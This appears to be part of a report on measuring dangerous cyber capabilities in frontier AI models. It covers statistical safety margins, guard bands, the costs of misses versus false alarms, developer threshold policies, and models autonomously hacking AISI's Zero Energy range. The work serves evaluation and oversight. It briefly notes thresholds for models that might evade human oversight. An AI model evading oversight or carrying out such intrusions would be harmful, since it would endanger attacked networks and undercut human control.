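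There is some disagreement about whether performance keeps improving as the budget for a run grows. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, with no sign of levelling off for some recent models. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off at some budget in every release period it covers, though the largest useful budget grew over time. Both could be right if the newest models level off at larger budgets than AISI tried.

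*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared longer sessions with repeated fresh starts for four agent systems, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measured performance in Elo points, a rating scale from chess. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one gains 400 points, because the best of the larger set beats the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven. At the largest budgets, every system gained fewer than 400 points from a tenfold longer session, so longer sessions still improved results but no longer had an advantage over starting again.

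One reason may be that agents get stuck. On three of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, at least 92% of the unsolved runs without feedback stopped because the model kept giving nearly the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten and kept the best team's result. This beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tried one. Every task had a way to score each attempt, so the result applies best to attackers who can also score theirs. A test of single agents, however many times the evaluator repeats it, may therefore understate what the same computing power can achieve.

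### Evidence that would fix the number

The wording of a threshold often gives some information about k. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists six companies' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold by attacking defended targets, where failures are risky, or by finding flaws, where failures are often harmless, so a single k can't suit both. One of Meta's thresholds requires "reliable exploitation" of flaws, which suggests a high pass rate. None of the listed thresholds gives a number of attempts.

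The Forum advises companies to state what skills, tools and resources an attack would require. Stating the number of attempts and the consequences of a failure as well would be a small addition. The Forum also notes that most of these policies concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally don't discuss highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Those groups have the resources for more attempts, but they may also have more to lose if an attempt raises an alarm.

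Defended ranges would provide the missing detection rates. AISI plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one approach, in which a second AI agent defends the network. This agent has the network's layout, monitors the logs and can cut off suspicious activity. On one platform it had a 30-minute head start. Because a language model generates the defender's responses, the defence also varies between runs, so evaluators will need more runs to measure it.

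Estimating d, the chance that a failed attempt is detected, also takes quite a lot of failed runs. If 20 failed runs raise no alarm, d could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For a model with a 5% pass rate, the chance of succeeding before detection could then range from 27% to 100%. It may be simpler to run whole campaigns, letting the agent retry until it succeeds or the defenders shut it out, and to report the share that succeed. That would also capture changes in d and the pass rate, p, during a campaign.

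Records of actual misuse could show whether the assumed attacker is realistic. Developers that monitor accounts can see how often people retry a blocked or failed request, how much they spend and when they give up. Companies that respond to break-ins can estimate how many failed attempts came before the successful one. Both sources miss attackers who were never noticed, so they tend to make detection look more likely than it is.

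The best evidence about users who have to judge the model's answers would come from controlled trials like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Besides scoring each group, such trials could record how many answers each participant asked for and whether they chose the best one. If novices given ten answers choose no better than chance, the developer should use the average score for that threat, but if they usually find the best answer, it should use pass@10.

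## How large the safety margin should be

After deciding which pass rate is dangerous and how many attempts to allow, a developer still has to decide how far below that rate the safeguards should start to apply. This distance is the safety margin. If the dangerous rate is 50%, a model that scores 38% may already be above it, because the test was imprecise or the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. The model may also exceed 50% before anyone tests it again.

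### What the margin has to cover

Part of the margin covers sampling error, the difference between the observed pass rate and the true one when the evaluator does a limited number of runs. The observed rate can be too high or too low, and the error shrinks with more runs.

The elicitation gap nearly always makes the score too low, and running the same agent more times doesn't reduce it. The gap can be large. In AISI's example of how success rises with the token budget, a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens instead of 50 million would have measured a success rate 25 points lower.

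The margin also has to allow for improvement before the next test, as the developer trains the model further and users build better tools for it. A simple estimate is the recent rate of improvement multiplied by the time until the next test. If scores have been rising by one point a month and the next test is three months away, the allowance is three points. To avoid counting the same improvement twice, developers should count a new tool in this allowance only if it depends on future advances, because the elicitation gap already covers tools that attackers could build today.

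Variation between runs widens the sampling error and makes the other two quantities hard to measure. Suppose better tools would raise a model's true pass rate on a task from 38% to 43%, and a developer does 150 runs with the old tools and 150 with the new ones. The developer has only about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1,500 runs with each set of tools. To have the same chance of detecting growth from 38% to 41% between two versions of the model, it would need about 4,200 runs of each version. A developer that finds no significant difference in a small test therefore has little reason to set either allowance to zero.

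### A guard band below the line

When an instrument is imprecise, the standard practice in measurement science is to accept only readings that are inside the limit by at least the instrument's largest possible error. Suppose a factory makes shafts that must be no more than 10.00 mm wide, and its gauge can be wrong by up to 0.03 mm. A shaft that measures 9.99 mm may be too wide, but any shaft that measures 9.97 mm or less is within the limit, so the inspector accepts only those. The range between 9.97 and 10.00 mm is called a guard band. Many shafts that measure in this range are fine, but the factory can't show that with this gauge.

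A developer can apply the same rule to a model by treating it as below the line only if

score + 1.645 × standard error + elicitation allowance + growth allowance < line

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and adding 1.645 standard errors to the score gives a one-sided 95% upper limit. In an invented example, the threshold is 50%, the model scores 38% with a standard error of 4 points, and the developer allows 5 points for elicitation and 3 for growth. The sampling margin is 1.645 × 4, or about 6.6 points, so the adjusted score is 38 + 6.6 + 5 + 3, or 52.6%. The developer would treat the model as over the threshold, even though its measured score was 12 points below.

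Getting the standard error down to 4 points at this score takes about 150 runs. With fewer runs, the guard band can cover most of the scores below the threshold. The table keeps the same 8 points for elicitation and growth, and uses exact binomial limits for the sampling error.

| Runs | Most successes that keep the model below the line | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 150 | 52 | 35% |
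| 1,000 | 393 | 39% |
| No limit | – | 42% |

With ten runs, two successes would be enough to put the model over the threshold. But if the model in the example still scored 38% after more than about 400 runs, its adjusted score would fall below 50% and it would be cleared. A developer that expects its model to be cleared therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. No number of runs will clear a model that scores above 42%, so its developer would instead have to show that the elicitation gap is smaller than 5 points, or test again sooner.

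The allowances of 5 and 3 points are best estimates of errors in a known direction, so the developer adds them in full. Any uncertainty about the allowances should go into the guard band. Independent standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the elicitation allowance had a standard error of 3 points, the combined standard error would be √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, and the adjusted score would be 54.2%. Adding up a separate worst case for each part of the margin would be too cautious, because independent worst cases seldom happen together.

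A margin in percentage points suits the average rule better than the one-success rule, under which any success means the model has crossed the threshold. A developer using the one-success rule can instead build the margin into the test, by allowing more attempts than a real attacker could make or by choosing a task somewhat easier than the real threat.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The 95% limit is a convention, and some developers may have good reason to be more or less cautious. They can work out how cautious to be from the costs of the two errors. Let P be the probability that the model is over the line, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, and leaving them off has an expected cost of P × M. The safeguards are therefore the cheaper choice when

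P > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The table shows how the guard band depends on this ratio, assuming normally distributed errors with a standard error of 4 points.

| How many times worse a miss is | Probability at which to apply safeguards | Guard band |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | None |
| 4 | 20% | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 4.8% | 6.7 points |
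| 100 | 1.0% | 9.3 points |

With the allowances for elicitation and growth, the model in the example has an estimated pass rate of 46%, one standard error below the 50% threshold. The chance that its true pass rate is above the threshold is about 16%. At that probability, the safeguards are justified only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. People who accept the same test results can therefore disagree about the safeguards if, for example, some of them think a miss is only twice as bad.

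The same rule can decide a case with very little data. After three successes in ten runs, there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is above 50%. That exceeds the 4.8% cut-off even before allowing for elicitation or growth.

The harm from a false alarm (F) and the harm from a missed crossing (M) are much harder to estimate than the pass rate. F depends mostly on how much the safeguards restrict, and M mostly on whether the developer is about to publish the weights. Developers can reduce F by applying safeguards provisionally while they do more tests, since a false alarm then leads to a few weeks of restrictions instead of permanent ones.

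The rule becomes less useful when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. If M is a thousand times F, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and no practical test can show that a probability is that low. The answer then depends mainly on what the evaluator assumed about very unlikely errors. In practice, a developer using this ratio would apply safeguards to nearly every model that it can't show fails the task badly, which is close to requiring the developer to rule out the capability. Even so, outsiders would learn more about a developer's caution from a published ratio than from a statement that its margin is appropriate.

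### False alarms from repeated tests

Developers test many versions of a model during training, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose ten successive checkpoints are all below the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The true figure will usually be lower, because the developer tests each checkpoint on the same tasks with the same tools, so some errors will recur. If false alarms always occurred on all ten tests together, the chance would stay at 5%.

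A guard band can make this problem worse. The rule in the worked example flags any model that scores above 35.4%. It would flag a model with a true pass rate of about 29% in only 5% of tests, but one with a true rate of 35.4% in half of them. Over ten independent tests, the rule would almost certainly flag the second model at least once, even though the full allowances for elicitation and growth would raise its pass rate to only 43.4%.

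The developer could cut each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.5%, which would keep the chance of any false alarm across ten tests near 5%. With a standard error of 4 points, that means raising the alarm level by 3.7 points, so the tests would miss more models that have crossed the threshold.

A better remedy is to follow each alarm with a fresh set of runs. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate and are independent, the chance that a safe checkpoint triggers both alarms is 0.25%, or about 2.5% over ten checkpoints. Requiring two alarms also means missing more dangerous models, since a test that catches 90% of them would catch only 81% if it had to do so twice. The developer can limit the harm by applying safeguards after the first alarm and removing them only if a larger second test clears the model. It should also base the final estimate on all the runs from both tests, because throwing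 out the first set when the second looks better would bias the result downwards.

Choosing how often to test partly means trading one of these problems against the other. In the example, testing every month instead of every three months would cut the growth allowance from 3 points to 1, but would create three times as many chances for a false alarm.

### Margins in published policies

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, which are its capability thresholds for severe harm, and places an alert threshold before each one. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so this margin mainly covers growth in capability between tests. Google can base the alert on test scores, expert opinion or other evidence. If models start improving faster, it may test more often or move the alert threshold to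 keep its "safety buffer" large enough.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, as it did when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That is sensible if the old threshold triggered too early, but it also lets Google move the threshold just after a model has crossed it. Google's framework doesn't give a number for the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has shrunk.

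In April 2026, Google added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might get round human oversight. Google has not yet set one for cyberattacks. A model that reaches a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. One that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe to deploy. A tracked level gives some protection if Google notices late that a model has reached the critical level above it.

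Google treats the elicitation gap differently for different risks. It expects that attackers may work much harder to draw out dangerous abilities than it does when testing for them, so it wants those tests to be conservative. It doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to speed up AI research with its models, so for that risk it may rely partly on how much its own work has accelerated. This is a reasonable argument for a smaller allowance for the gap, provided that Google can measure the acceleration well.

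Google does a full assessment before it first releases a frontier model. Later versions need another if they are materially more capable and Google thinks the change could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. Google checks for such changes after rounds of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour. It may use quick versions of its early warning tests for these checks.

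The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most explicit rules on margins. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for possible improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that users get round or switch off. A pass rate can't reflect the last of these, so developers have to allow for it separately.

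Under the Code, companies should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This could be the best source for the size of a margin. If a developer retested its last eight models six months after release and found that they scored 7 points higher on average than in the original tests, it could base its margin on that difference instead of guessing.

The Code addresses sampling error mainly in its definition of rigorous testing. Developers can show rigour by using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, and repeating tests under different conditions. The Code gives these as examples, and it sets no minimum number of runs or size for the margin. A developer that did ten runs and left a 5-point margin could say that it had considered everything on the list.

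Regulators can check such a claim more easily than the public can. Companies must give the EU's AI Office details of their margins and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for going ahead. They must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

Companies that sign the Code also agree to run quick tests at points in a model's life that they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They have to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They also have to forecast when they will reach the next level of risk. A developer could use this forecast to set its growth allowance.

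METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put these rules into practice. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer and doesn't present it as an ideal policy. The developer would run quick tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled, and after each phase of post-training. Other possible triggers include giving the model new tools or opening it to more teams. In the August 2025 version, one cyber threshold specifies a pass rate. To meet it, a well-elicited model must solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A developer could put a guard band below a pass rate like this, but it is hard to say what a margin of 5 points would mean for a threshold such as "significantly help".

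### How late a test can detect a crossing

A margin also has to make up for gaps in the set of tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. Their estimate for an AI system is the highest level at which it passes any test.

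Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, which can vary along the scale. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ₓʸ r(u) du)

The formula is easier to interpret if the sensitivity is a constant, k. The estimate then falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average, which is the bias. If the threshold is at y*, the chance of detecting that a system has crossed it is

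P(detected) = 1 − exp(−k × (y − y*))

Suppose k is 0.2 on a scale of 100 points. The tests would underestimate a highly capable system by about 5 points on average. They would have a 63% chance of detecting a system 5 points past the threshold and a 95% chance of detecting one 15 points past. If systems improved by one point a month, the lag between the crossing and a round of tests with a 95% chance of detecting it would be 15 months. Doubling the sensitivity, by adding tests or running each one more times, would halve both the bias and the lag.

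Missing tests can be worse than weak ones. If no test covers the first 10 points above the threshold, nobody can detect a crossing until a system is more than 10 points past the threshold, even by repeating the existing tests many times. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend spending on tests close to what current systems can do, which track progress, and on tests for much more dangerous abilities, which limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed.

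Their simulations point to two main reasons for bias and lag. Uncertainty about how AI capabilities will develop makes it hard to know which tests to build, and competition between developers can leave too little money for testing or keep people from acting on good results.

This model alone isn't enough to set the size of a margin. It assumes that no system can pass a test above its level, which rules out false alarms, and that a single scale can rank every danger. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests is usually difficult to measure. But the model shows why a margin that covers only sampling error is too small when a set of tests has gaps.

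### How fast models crossed Zero Energy

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, shows how little warning a margin may give. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports results that AISI published on 1 December 2026 for three OpenAI models.

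| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, and a twelfth ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Eleven successes out of eleven imply a true pass rate of at least 76%, at 95% confidence. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If Sol had failed all of ten runs, its true pass rate could still have been as high as 26%. Even then, the rise between the two models would have been about 50 points, which is more than a growth allowance of 3 points, or even 30, would have covered.

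Long tasks make jumps like this more likely. In the simple calculation for a 32-step attack, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises the share of complete runs from 3% to 72%. A model can therefore be close to solving the whole task while its pass rate is still near zero, so the pass rate on the threshold task gives poor early warning. Easier ranges and counts of completed steps should give more notice. In April, about five months before GPT-6 Astra came out, AISI reported that Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones, though that was a different company's model on a much weaker network.

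AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, longer than the gap between the model that never solved it and the first that did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If new tests take that long to build, evaluators have to start on them while models are still failing the current ones, or the new tests may be too easy by the time they are ready.

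Testing every six months would also have been too slow to catch this change. Developers that test every new model before release would have caught it, but possibly only after their own staff had been using the model for some time. OpenAI began treating Astra as possibly Critical in August, before the model finished training.

The results probably overstate how easily the models could have broken in from outside. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI said they were in effect starting with a foothold. The next version of the range will test starting from outside and starting from a foothold separately. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching for attacks, and AISI had switched off the models'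 cyber safeguards.

Other evidence suggests the results understate what the models can do. AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling", and thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If so, part of the apparent jump came from an elicitation gap in the test of Sol, the older model, which may have been much closer to the line than its failures suggested. Neither the head start nor Sol's possible elicitation gap has been quantified, and both could easily be larger than the sampling error.

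AISI concluded that the models could break into a better-protected network without human help, by routes that nobody had planted. This is directly relevant to one of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both Astra models now solve the range every time, so further improvement can show up in time and cost but not in the pass rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per solution was about 60% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, so the same budget would pay for about two and a half times as many attacks.
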